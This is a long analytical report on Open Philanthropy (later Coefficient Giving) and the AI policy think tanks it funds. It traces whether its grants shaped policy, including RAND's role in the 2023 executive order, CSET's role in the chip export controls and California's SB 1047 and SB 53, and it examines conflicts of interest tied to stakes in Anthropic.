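A government may hesitate to restrict its own developers if it expects other countries to leave theirs unrestricted. An international agreement could reduce that hesitation, but only if each country can check that the others are complying. Governments might eventually use chip tracking to verify a limit on large data centres.

The Safe AI Forum works at an earlier stage, helping Chinese and Western scientists agree on what would be dangerous. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists in its dialogues proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement doesn't bind any government, but negotiators can use it as a limit that experts from both sides accept.

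Muehlhauser left new global agreements off his 2023 list because he had not seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He thought the United States should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to follow, as it had with its October 2022 chip controls. By 2026, international governance was one of the six areas in the call for proposals, which asked for work on cooperation between the main states, although many of the details he thought were missing had still not been filled in.

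### Where funded groups disagree

These disagreements are clearest over state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has received money from the Action Fund, campaigned in 2025 against a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. That year, Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed that Congress override some state laws and require the largest developers to disclose more about safety. One national rule is cheaper to follow, but it protects the public less if it is weaker than the state laws it replaces.

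Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for the Foundation for American Innovation's research and advocacy on AI safety, and later a $423,500 "exit grant". Ball joined the foundation in 2025, two years after the first grant, so his proposal is poor evidence of what the money paid for. It does show how much groups that have taken the funder's money can differ on policy.

Congress has moved towards the states' side of this argument. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported in July that the original FRONTIER Act would set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, Hashim and colleagues found that neither the revised version nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally signed on to the new version.

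Ball also disagreed with the licensing approach that GovAI's researchers had discussed. In another 2025 proposal, he suggested that the government authorise private regulators and protect developers from some lawsuits if they chose to be overseen by one. This would give companies a reason to accept outside checks, but it would also make them less liable when those checks fail.

Another dispute concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Seger and colleagues argued in GovAI's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models may be too dangerous to release this way, because a developer can't take them back. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues replied that researchers had not yet shown how much risk such models add beyond that of search engines and other existing tools. Percy Liang, one of Kapoor's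 co-authors, had received Open Philanthropy money for technical research at Stanford. Muehlhauser's proposal to control the export of frontier models would in practice rule out open release of the most capable ones, since anything on a public website is available abroad.

Another policy question is whether to slow AI down. Open Philanthropy lists grants to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangerous technologies, for every year from 2015 to 2018. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Senator Bernie Sanders now wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The SAFE AI Act is closer to Muehlhauser's preference for a brake that governments can use later.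 It would let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's models improve, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The Institute for Progress wants parts of the AI industry to grow faster. Fist and Datta (2024) argued for quicker approval of American data centres, along with stronger security, in the institute's *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*. That seems to conflict with Muehlhauser's doubts about policies that boost American AI. But he allowed for a possible exception when discussing skilled immigration, which moves talent to the United States without creating more of it. The same reasoning could apply to data centres that companies would otherwise build in countries with weaker security. If faster approval mostly adds to the world's total computing power, however, it would bring transformative AI sooner, which is what worried him.

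## Whether funded work has changed policy

Governments have adopted several policies that Open Philanthropy's grantees proposed, and people from two of its largest grantees, RAND and CSET, worked directly on some of them. It is much harder to tell whether those policies would have been different without the grantees, or whether the same people would have done the same work without the grants.

### Why influence is hard to measure

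Many groups usually push for a policy at once, and each has a reason to claim the credit. Officials rarely explain what persuaded them, and they may not know. Funders also like to back groups that are likely to succeed, so when a group does succeed, the policy might have passed without its work.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, political scientist Steven Teles and former foundation official Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform worked for decades and spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions made a similar effort with a similar strategy, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck, in which case a funder that judged the campaigns by their results would have learned the wrong lesson from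 both.

Interim goals are not a much better guide, because a small early victory can convince politicians they have dealt with a problem, or alert opponents who had not been paying attention. The hearings, co-sponsors and meetings that a funder counts as progress may therefore set its cause back.

A policy victory is weak evidence of a grant's effect. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of adoption without the grant and a 65% chance with it. If the government adopts the rule, the probability that the grant made the difference is 5 in 65, or about 8%, assuming that the grant could only help. The grantee can still truthfully report that it campaigned for the rule and won. The grant might also have been a bargain, since five percentage points on an important rule can be worth far more than a think tank's salaries, but nobody can observe either probability.

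Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on judgement and good contacts. They found the methods used to evaluate clinics or job training almost useless for it. Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes their view as one side of a debate over whether, when and how to evaluate advocacy groups.

### Tracing a policy from report to rule

An investigator can still work backwards from a particular policy:

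1. Get the exact text and date of the policy, and any earlier drafts.
2. Find out what the think tank had proposed by then. A report that came out after officials had decided can't have persuaded them.
3. Compare the texts. A shared idea is weak evidence because ideas circulate widely, but an unusual number or phrase is stronger.
4. Look for contact, such as meetings, drafts sent to officials, or staff who took government jobs.
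5. Ask the people involved, and give more weight to those with nothing to gain from their answer.
6. Look for other sources of the same idea, and for signs that officials already favoured it.
7. Check whether the grant paid for the work, and whether the think tank would have done it anyway.
8. See whether the policy lasted.

Most claims about think tanks' influence rest on the third and fourth steps. The sixth and seventh steps, which determine the grant's counterfactual effect (the difference it made), are the hardest to complete.

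### The nuclear precedent

Open Philanthropy's favourite example of a foundation changing policy is the Carnegie-backed report on Soviet nuclear weapons that preceded the Nunn-Lugar programme of 1991. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged the meeting at which Ash Carter and his co-authors briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar. Nunn, who had little to gain from crediting a foundation, said in 1995 that the report had "an astounding effect", and that he and Lugar then built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks.

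However, in a book quoted in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's own account, Carter and William Perry write that the two senators and their aides were already "working on a similar scheme" when Carter briefed them. Carter stayed behind after the meeting to draft the legislation with three of the aides. The detail about the earlier scheme is probably true, because Carter would have left it out if he had wanted to exaggerate his own influence.

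The senators might therefore have introduced some kind of bill without the report. Carter's work more plausibly added speed, technical detail and an expert whom other senators would believe. That could still have been very valuable, because the Soviet Union had only weeks left. But it would be wrong to credit the report with all 7,600 warheads that the programme dismantled or eliminated, because arms treaties would presumably have led to the destruction of some of them anyway.

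The case also can't show how often such grants succeed, because Open Philanthropy chose it for its success and nobody has counted the foundation-funded reports from the same period that senators ignored. Muehlhauser said he was not comparing AI with loose nuclear weapons. He used the case only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and the evidence supports that claim.

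### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report on the training, security and safety testing of their most powerful models (Federal Register 2023, Section 4.2). Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

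Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to train a model that requires 10^26 operations.

Six weeks before the order, RAND's Jeff Alstott had given a Senate subcommittee six proposals. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, suggested the same figure of 10^26 operations. The two texts compare as follows:

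| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners report large clusters, for example those with over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them for very large jobs | Required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, and began rules for identifying foreign customers |
| Require security for models trained with perhaps more than 10^26 operations | Required companies to report their security measures for models above 10^26 |
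| Require independent assessments during training and before release, and allow officials to hold back unsafe models | Required companies to report the results of safety tests |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent in sections 4.2 and 4.3, which cover model safety and infrastructure |
| Require gene synthesis companies to check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage screening, including of customers |
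| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Ordered criteria for identifying dangerous sequences, as part of the same framework |

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told RAND in a letter that the order "captures all six" recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The table suggests that the order covered most of the same subjects but didn't adopt the substance of the recommendations. Alstott wanted requirements and a way to stop unsafe models, while the order mostly asked companies for information. The order's threshold for clusters was also looser than his. A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform roughly one to four quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, depending on how its maker counted them, so the order's threshold equaled 25,000 to 100,000 chips.

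The figure of 10^26 is the closest match between the texts, but Alstott described it as several times more than any existing model had used, and anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest models of 2023 could have chosen it. It is also unclear whether the idea appeared first in his testimony or in the draft executive order. If RAND staff were already helping with the order in September, Alstott may have been describing to the Senate an idea already in the White House's draft.

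The evidence of contact between RAND and the White House is stronger than the match between RAND's work and the order. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The letter also says that Matheny, RAND's president, had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has denied that Matheny had any role in writing the order. Both Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND, so they knew the officials and how such orders are written.

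RAND also said that none of this was improper. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, told VentureBeat for *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. "It is literally what we do," he said. He added that he and his centre had not known about the order, and that companies had voluntarily committed to the White House to protect their model weights months before his team's report on the subject.

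Those commitments are a good reason not to credit RAND's report with the order's rules on model weights. But Nevo could speak only for his own centre, and one of his co-authors on the report was Alstott, who played a central role in the drafting, according to Politico.

Some members of Congress were also worried about RAND's relationship with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that the order put in charge of guidance on testing AI. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety, reportedly including work at RAND. They complained that researchers in the field often cited one another and had faced too little outside criticism, and they wanted NIST to choose recipients openly and on merit. The letter concerned money RAND might receive, so it shows political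 unease about RAND but isn't evidence that RAND influenced the order. The next year, Cruz demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order.

The dates of the grants help show whether Open Philanthropy's money made any difference. Its $10.5 million gift to RAND, dated October 2023 in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, almost certainly came too late to pay for the drafting, though an earlier gift in April could have. But Matheny had already asked Congress in March to consider tracking powerful AI hardware and what people use it for, one of eight proposals in his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), so neither gift gave him the idea. The money may have given RAND more people to work on such ideas, and so made it more useful to a White House in a hurry.

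RAND very probably affected the wording of section 4. It is much less clear that there would have been no reporting rules without RAND, since the White House had already obtained voluntary promises on testing and security and was looking for stronger measures.

Donald Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term (law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), this immediately stopped work on its main safety and transparency requirements. Teles and Schmitt urge funders to ask whether a policy lasts, and by that standard the order did badly. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, it is quick to obtain and just as easy for the next president to cancel.

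President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI has been revoked, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, defining frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If RAND did help put that threshold into the order, its most lasting effect may be on state laws it did not help draft.

### CSET and the chip controls

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the software and machines used to make them. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. Of the policies plausibly linked to Open Philanthropy's grants, these rules have had the largest effects, and the link is mainly through people.

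CSET's founding director, Matheny, held senior technology posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement using records the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government repaid the university every month, so taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy bore the cost. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's 2021 paper on the chip supply chain, joined the National Security Council that April as a director for technology.

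Alan Estevez, who became the Commerce Department's head of export controls in the spring of 2022, places Matheny close to the decision. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, he recalls a breakfast at which Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, another White House official, told him they were planning something big and would need his help. The controls came about six months later. Estevez's recollection is useful evidence because he had no connection with CSET to defend.

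CSET's published work matched the rule in subject and general approach. Khan's paper had called for controls on chipmaking machines. CSET researchers also found that the Chinese military depended on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. In 2022 one of them, Emily Weinstein, proposed a new export control regime to a commission that advises Congress on China. But nobody has published a line-by-line comparison showing CSET's wording in the rule. Khan also wanted allies to act together on the machines, while the United States began alone and restricted the chips as well.

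Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and that he took direction only from Biden and his senior aides. The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET don't mean that CSET or its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

Others also pushed hard for such controls. The first Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chip technology and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. Officials in both parties wanted to go further. Without CSET, the Biden administration would probably still have tightened the rules in some way.

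CSET's most likely contribution was to make the rules more precise and perhaps to bring them about sooner. A government that wants to hold back China's AI needs to know which chips matter, which machines make them and which countries could supply replacements. Few people had studied those questions in public before 2021, and one of them, CSET's founder Matheny, was now at the National Security Council. Teles and Schmitt point out that an advocacy group that keeps losing good staff may be succeeding, because other institutions benefit. CSET fit that description in 2021. However, Matheny had run an intelligence research agency before Open Philanthropy funded him, and he might have gone to the White House without founding a think tank.

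Even a large effect here would not make the grant a clear success by the funder's own standards. Open Philanthropy created CSET partly because it thought national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries, yet the policy most closely associated with CSET's former staff is an attempt to keep China behind. Muehlhauser, the head of the funder's AI governance work, was unsure whether the controls, CSET's most important apparent result, did good or harm, and he left them off his 2023 list.

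The controls have lasted better than the executive order, though they have changed substantially. The Examiner says the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", probably meaning a much broader January 2025 rule that limited sales to most of the world.

### Why federal testing returned in 2026

The federal government became interested in testing frontier models again in 2026. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported in May that the change followed an uproar over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called it a "180" for an administration that had opposed regulation. Officials justified the change by citing cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure, and said less about the existential dangers that had worried the Biden administration.

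A later executive order calls for a classified process to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The decision depends on a model's ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks rather than on the computing power used to train it, which was the basis of RAND's proposed threshold.

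Open Philanthropy's grantees had argued for years that governments should test frontier models, but there is no public evidence that any of them helped write the order or persuaded the officials who did. A frightening new model explains the order's timing much better than their advocacy does. The grants may have helped less visibly, by training people who knew how to test models when the White House suddenly wanted them to. Showing this would require finding out who designed the tests and how they learned to do it.

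### A bill that failed

Grantees' policy efforts have sometimes failed. In 2024, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had supported, co-sponsored a California bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

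It is unclear whether any of Open Philanthropy's money paid for work on the bill. The advocacy arm is legally separate from the research group, so general support for one isn't evidence of what the other spent.

An evaluator in October 2024 would have recorded a failure after an expensive fight. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The earlier defeat may have helped SB 53 pass by showing what the governor would accept. Teles and Schmitt describe a similar case, the Equal Rights Amendment, which was never added to the US Constitution but led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. The fight in California may also have helped to unite the opponents of state AI laws, who asked Congress in 2025 to block such laws. An evaluator would therefore have to judge both whether the campaign advanced AI regulation in California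 and whether it endangered state AI laws in Congress.

### How the funder judges its own grants

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants, Muehlhauser was unusually frank about how little the organization could measure. He listed examples of outside work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good future with transformative AI, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it. In a footnote, he added that each had presumably helped "by only a very small amount", and that he usually remained somewhat unsure whether the effect was good.

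The same account lists 37 grants, with an estimate of the share of each that went to AI governance. The estimate was more than 90% for 22 grants and less than 35% for 11. Muehlhauser called these numbers "just guesses" that played no official part in the budget. Because the funder had to guess how much it had spent on governance, it could not calculate a precise benefit per dollar.

Coefficient Giving's staff use check-ins and renewal reviews to help decide what to fund next. These don't show what would have happened without the grant, which is harder to determine, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published any attempt to determine it for its AI policy grants.

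Critics within the effective altruism movement, some of whom advise other large donors, say this monitoring is weak. They want evaluators from outside the funder because people tend to judge their own decisions kindly. Many have worked in global health, where charities routinely agree on indicators in advance and report whether they met them. They argue that a policy group could do the same in a few minutes if the indicators were simple. Some think that funders who expect transformative AI within a few years have decided that checking takes too long, and now give largely on trust.

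The choice of indicators matters as much as having them. A fellowship can count how many people it has placed in government and how many are still there two years later, but a person can hold a government job for years without changing policy. One donor adviser recalled an organisation that reported it as a success when someone it had placed wrote a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite. The example shows how a true report can mislead, but the adviser did not name the organisation or its funder, so it is not evidence about Coefficient Giving in particular.

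Defenders of the current approach reply that the field is unusual and that people inside it can judge the work better than an outside evaluator. They have a point that the field is unusual. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the dangers these groups worry about may appear only in the future, which limits what the groups can learn now about which strategies work. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a reporting rule prevented the way a malaria charity can count deaths, and the effect is even harder to judge if the rule lasted only 15 months.

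A funder should be modest about claiming that its grants changed policy, but it should still check the earlier steps. An evaluator can find out whether officials read a report and asked for more, and whether its proposals appeared in a policy draft.

Teles and Schmitt offer some support to both sides. They say funders should judge whole organisations over many years and their grants as a portfolio, which resembles Open Philanthropy's decision to give Matheny millions of dollars to spend as he saw fit. They also praise conservative foundations whose staff read their grantees' work instead of demanding reports full of dubious numbers. But their approach demands a lot of the evaluator. They compare the job to that of a foreign intelligence analyst piecing together the truth from biased sources, since grantees exaggerate, rivals are too harsh and friends are too generous.

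The staff who recommend Coefficient Giving's grants have many of the contacts needed to evaluate them, but they also have a reason to conclude that they chose well. One percent of the $140 million that the AI governance team directed in 2025 is $1.4 million, which could employ several experienced people full-time as separate evaluators. They would mainly struggle to get access to records, since governments keep most drafts and emails private for years. For example, the Examiner published the records of Buchanan's hiring about five years after he joined the White House.

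## Threats to the independence of funded think tanks

Many AI policy groups get most of their income from Coefficient Giving, so they have a reason to keep its staff happy. The couple who supply most of that money have owned a large stake in Anthropic, a company that many of the groups' proposals would regulate. There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving has ever told a think tank what to conclude, but a funder can influence conclusions without dictating them.

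### Influence without orders

The simplest way for a funder to influence a think tank is to choose people who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy did this when it backed CSET partly because Jason Matheny seemed to share its aims. Such a choice changes the debate without changing anyone's mind, because it gives people who agree with the funder salaries, research assistants and time to return calls from Senate aides.

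Renewals can also gradually shift the balance of views among funded groups, even if no group changes its position. Suppose a funder that favours licences for frontier models supports 100 groups, 50 that favour licences and 50 that oppose them. In each round, it renews 90% of the supporters and 70% of the opponents, perhaps only because it finds arguments for a familiar conclusion more convincing. After three rounds, about 36 supporters and 17 opponents still have grants, so the supporters' share has grown from 50% to 68%.

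Staff may also shape their work around what they guess the funder wants. For example, a small institute's only large grant might be due to end in eight months when its best analyst drafts a paper arguing that chip tracking won't work. The director could publish it, ask for a softer summary or suggest another subject. Nobody at the funder would need to know the draft existed, which makes this kind of influence very hard to detect.

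Grantees can more easily guess what a funder wants when its staff publish their opinions, as Luke Muehlhauser did with his 12 ideas for regulation. Keeping those opinions private would probably be worse, since grantees would still guess and outsiders would know less. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals offered a partial remedy by inviting research that criticized current policy ideas.

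### Telling agreement from pressure

An official who reads a funded report needs to know whether the donor picked an analyst who already agreed with it or the analyst changed the conclusion to protect a grant. A report with a changed conclusion is worth much less than one that gives the analyst's honest opinion, though even with an honest report the official should wonder who failed to get funding.

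Researchers can try to separate a funder's influence from its choice of like-minded grantees by following the same organisations before and after they receive money. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, did something close to this by matching donations from corporate foundations with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Comments from a company's recent grantees also resembled the company's own more closely than other nonprofits' comments did.

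Long-standing agreement doesn't easily explain the change in timing, because a nonprofit that had always shared the company's interests should have been commenting all along. But a company might donate when it learns that a friendly nonprofit is about to comment, or the donation might pay for staff who have time to write comments. The study is therefore better evidence that donations affect what nonprofits talk about than that they change what nonprofits believe. It also concerns companies with a direct interest in the rules, so it is an imperfect guide to the effects of philanthropists' donations.

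Interviews can reveal papers that analysts chose not to write. In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of research on nuclear weapons policy and reported that some analysts censored themselves for fear of losing funding. This is more direct evidence of pressure, but interviews can't show how common that pressure is.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI policy think tanks. One could examine the Foundation for American Innovation, which received an "exit grant" when Open Philanthropy ended its support. A researcher could compare its papers on AI safety from before, during and after the funding with those of a similar institute that never received such funding. If the foundation moved back toward its earlier positions after the funding ended, pressure from the funder would be a plausible explanation.

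In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the best-known academic study of the field, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine how its members came to share their ideas. They argue that effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety drew several communities into one. This community, they say, develops and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. According to a summary of a talk by Shazeda Ahmed at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so they continue to influence the debate.

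A donor can pay for all four of these without interfering in a think tank's reports. Someone who gets career advice from a funded charity, reads funded forecasts and then joins a funded institute may sincerely reach the same conclusions as the donor. But a description of the community can't show whether the grants created its shared beliefs or went to people who already had them. Prizes can also reward dissent, as when Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in 2023 for essays that might change its mind about AI.

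AI safety researchers built much of their field outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from strangers. If a think tank sends its draft only to people at other Coefficient Giving grantees, the reviewers may know the subject well but share the author's assumptions.

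### A field with one main funder

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged part of the problem. In October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it appealed for other donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged newcomers to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. It had also told applicants for AI governance grants that each of the other philanthropists it advised gave far less to the subject than it did.

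A funder's mistakes do more harm when few others fund the same work. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal. A single funder would leave a fifth of good proposals without money, while five funders judging independently would all reject only about one in 3,000. Real funders talk to each other and make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, but even a second independent opinion would help.

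The appeal also served Coefficient Giving's own plans. A month later, the organization took its new name and opened its funds to outside donors. Those donors add money, but the same staff still choose the grants. Transformer similarly argued that donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees will correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots only if the employees make their own funding decisions. Transformer itself depends on Coefficient Giving, its main funder, as the article discloses.

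### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's financial ties to AI companies began in March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI and less from the money. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

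Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close ties when it announced the grant. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. According to the New York Times article that Jacobine reposted, Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. The Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year. Helen Toner, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET, joined OpenAI's board that September.

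In October 2023, CSET published a paper, co-written by Toner, that criticised OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for releasing its chatbot more cautiously. Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, complained to her about the paper. CSET's main funder had once supported OpenAI, and Moskovitz had since invested in Anthropic. There is no evidence that his investment affected the paper, and Toner's board seat gave her some reason to favour OpenAI. But few readers could have known about all these connections or how to allow for them.

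### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, and served as a nonvoting board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times about the transfer but would not name the nonprofit. Longterm Wiki puts the stake's value at the time of the transfer at $500 million, but this figure comes from a secondary source.

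The Times gave no exact value for the stake when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so any figure more precise than "billions" is an estimate. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $1.1 trillion the day after it listed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). If the $500 million was based on the March 2025 valuation, the stake was 0.8% of the company and would now be worth about $9 billion. If it was based on the September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the stake would now be worth $3 billion.

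Both results are too high because Anthropic has issued new shares since then, so each old share is a smaller part of the company. The price has also slipped. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value was closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. A range of $2 billion to $8 billion seems reasonable.

Tax filings will probably settle the matter only if a private foundation holds the shares, and not a donor-advised fund.

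Karnofsky's ties are more personal because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose shares were worth about $20 billion after the listing. He also works at Anthropic, where he led development of the safety policy it published in February 2026, according to Transformer. In 2024, he was still a director of the Action Fund, which can pay for unlimited lobbying. Muehlhauser, who then ran all of the funder's AI governance work, sat on Anthropic's board until that year.

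Some think tank leaders have themselves had ties to Anthropic. When the company announced a trust in 2023 to help choose its directors, Matheny, RAND's president, was one of the first trustees. He held the post while RAND staff were helping the White House with its executive order on AI, and stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. In 2025, Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, became a trustee. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they don't gain when the share price rises, but they do have responsibilities connected with the company.

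Coefficient Giving itself invests in companies whose work it thinks will make AI safer or prevent pandemics. In October 2026 it adopted a policy of immediately giving away any shares it receives this way, to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, which announced the policy in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies.

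This is a strong rule, though "by default" leaves room for exceptions. Coefficient Giving has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, so if valuable shares allowed it to give the foundation less cash, it would still benefit indirectly from a rising share price. The rule applies to Coefficient Giving's future investments, and Moskovitz and Tuna had already put their Anthropic stake in a different nonprofit.

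### Would the proposals help Anthropic?

These ties have led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they regulate instead of the public. The usual argument is that expensive safety rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, though whether they would depends on the rule.

| Proposal | Possible gain for Anthropic | Possible cost to Anthropic | Likely overall effect |
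|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Weaker Chinese rivals, more chips for American buyers | Small, since Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them | Gain |
| Limits on open-weight models | Fewer free alternatives to its paid models | Very small | Gain |
| Faster approval of data centres | More computing power, sooner | Its rivals benefit too | Gain |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Already publishes a plan, so has less to change | A public record of its failures, and possible fines | Small |
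| Independent audits | A heavier burden on smaller firms | Fees, and findings it might not like | Unclear |
| Approval before release | Harder for new firms to enter | Delay or refusal for its best models | Probably a cost |
| Liability for harm | An advantage if it really is more careful | Very large claims after an accident | Cost |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Might preserve an existing lead | Slower growth in the product investors are paying for | Cost |

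The argument about smaller competitors has some merit. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can prevent this disparity by exempting small firms. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic has to comply with those duties and most start-ups do not.

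The dates count against the charge that funding for work on chip export controls was mainly meant to help Anthropic, although export controls fit that charge better than other policies do. CSET published Saif Khan's paper on the chip supply chain in January 2021, four months before Anthropic announced the funding round that Moskovitz joined. Muehlhauser also left export controls off his list while he was on Anthropic's board, and a funder mainly trying to help the company would have been more enthusiastic about them.

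The fight over California's SB 1047 supports the same conclusion, because campaigners from a group that the funder had supported wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic asked for major amendments, including removing provisions that let the state sue a developer before any harm had occurred. It said the benefits probably outweighed the costs only after legislators had weakened the bill.

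Anthropic wants some regulation. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules. The donation could mean that the company expects to profit from the rules, or that its leaders believe what they say about the danger.

Refusals are harder to interpret than grants. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is consistent with her explanation, since a pause would cost Anthropic a lot, but also with Muehlhauser's published view that being able to slow AI later matters more than slowing it now. But he was an unpaid director of Anthropic when he wrote that, and an outsider can't tell how much the role affected his thinking.

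Moskovitz has since called for a slowdown himself, telling the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Elmore's accusation will look much weaker if Moskovitz's foundation starts to fund groups that campaign for a slowdown, but his statement will count for less if the foundation continues to refuse them.

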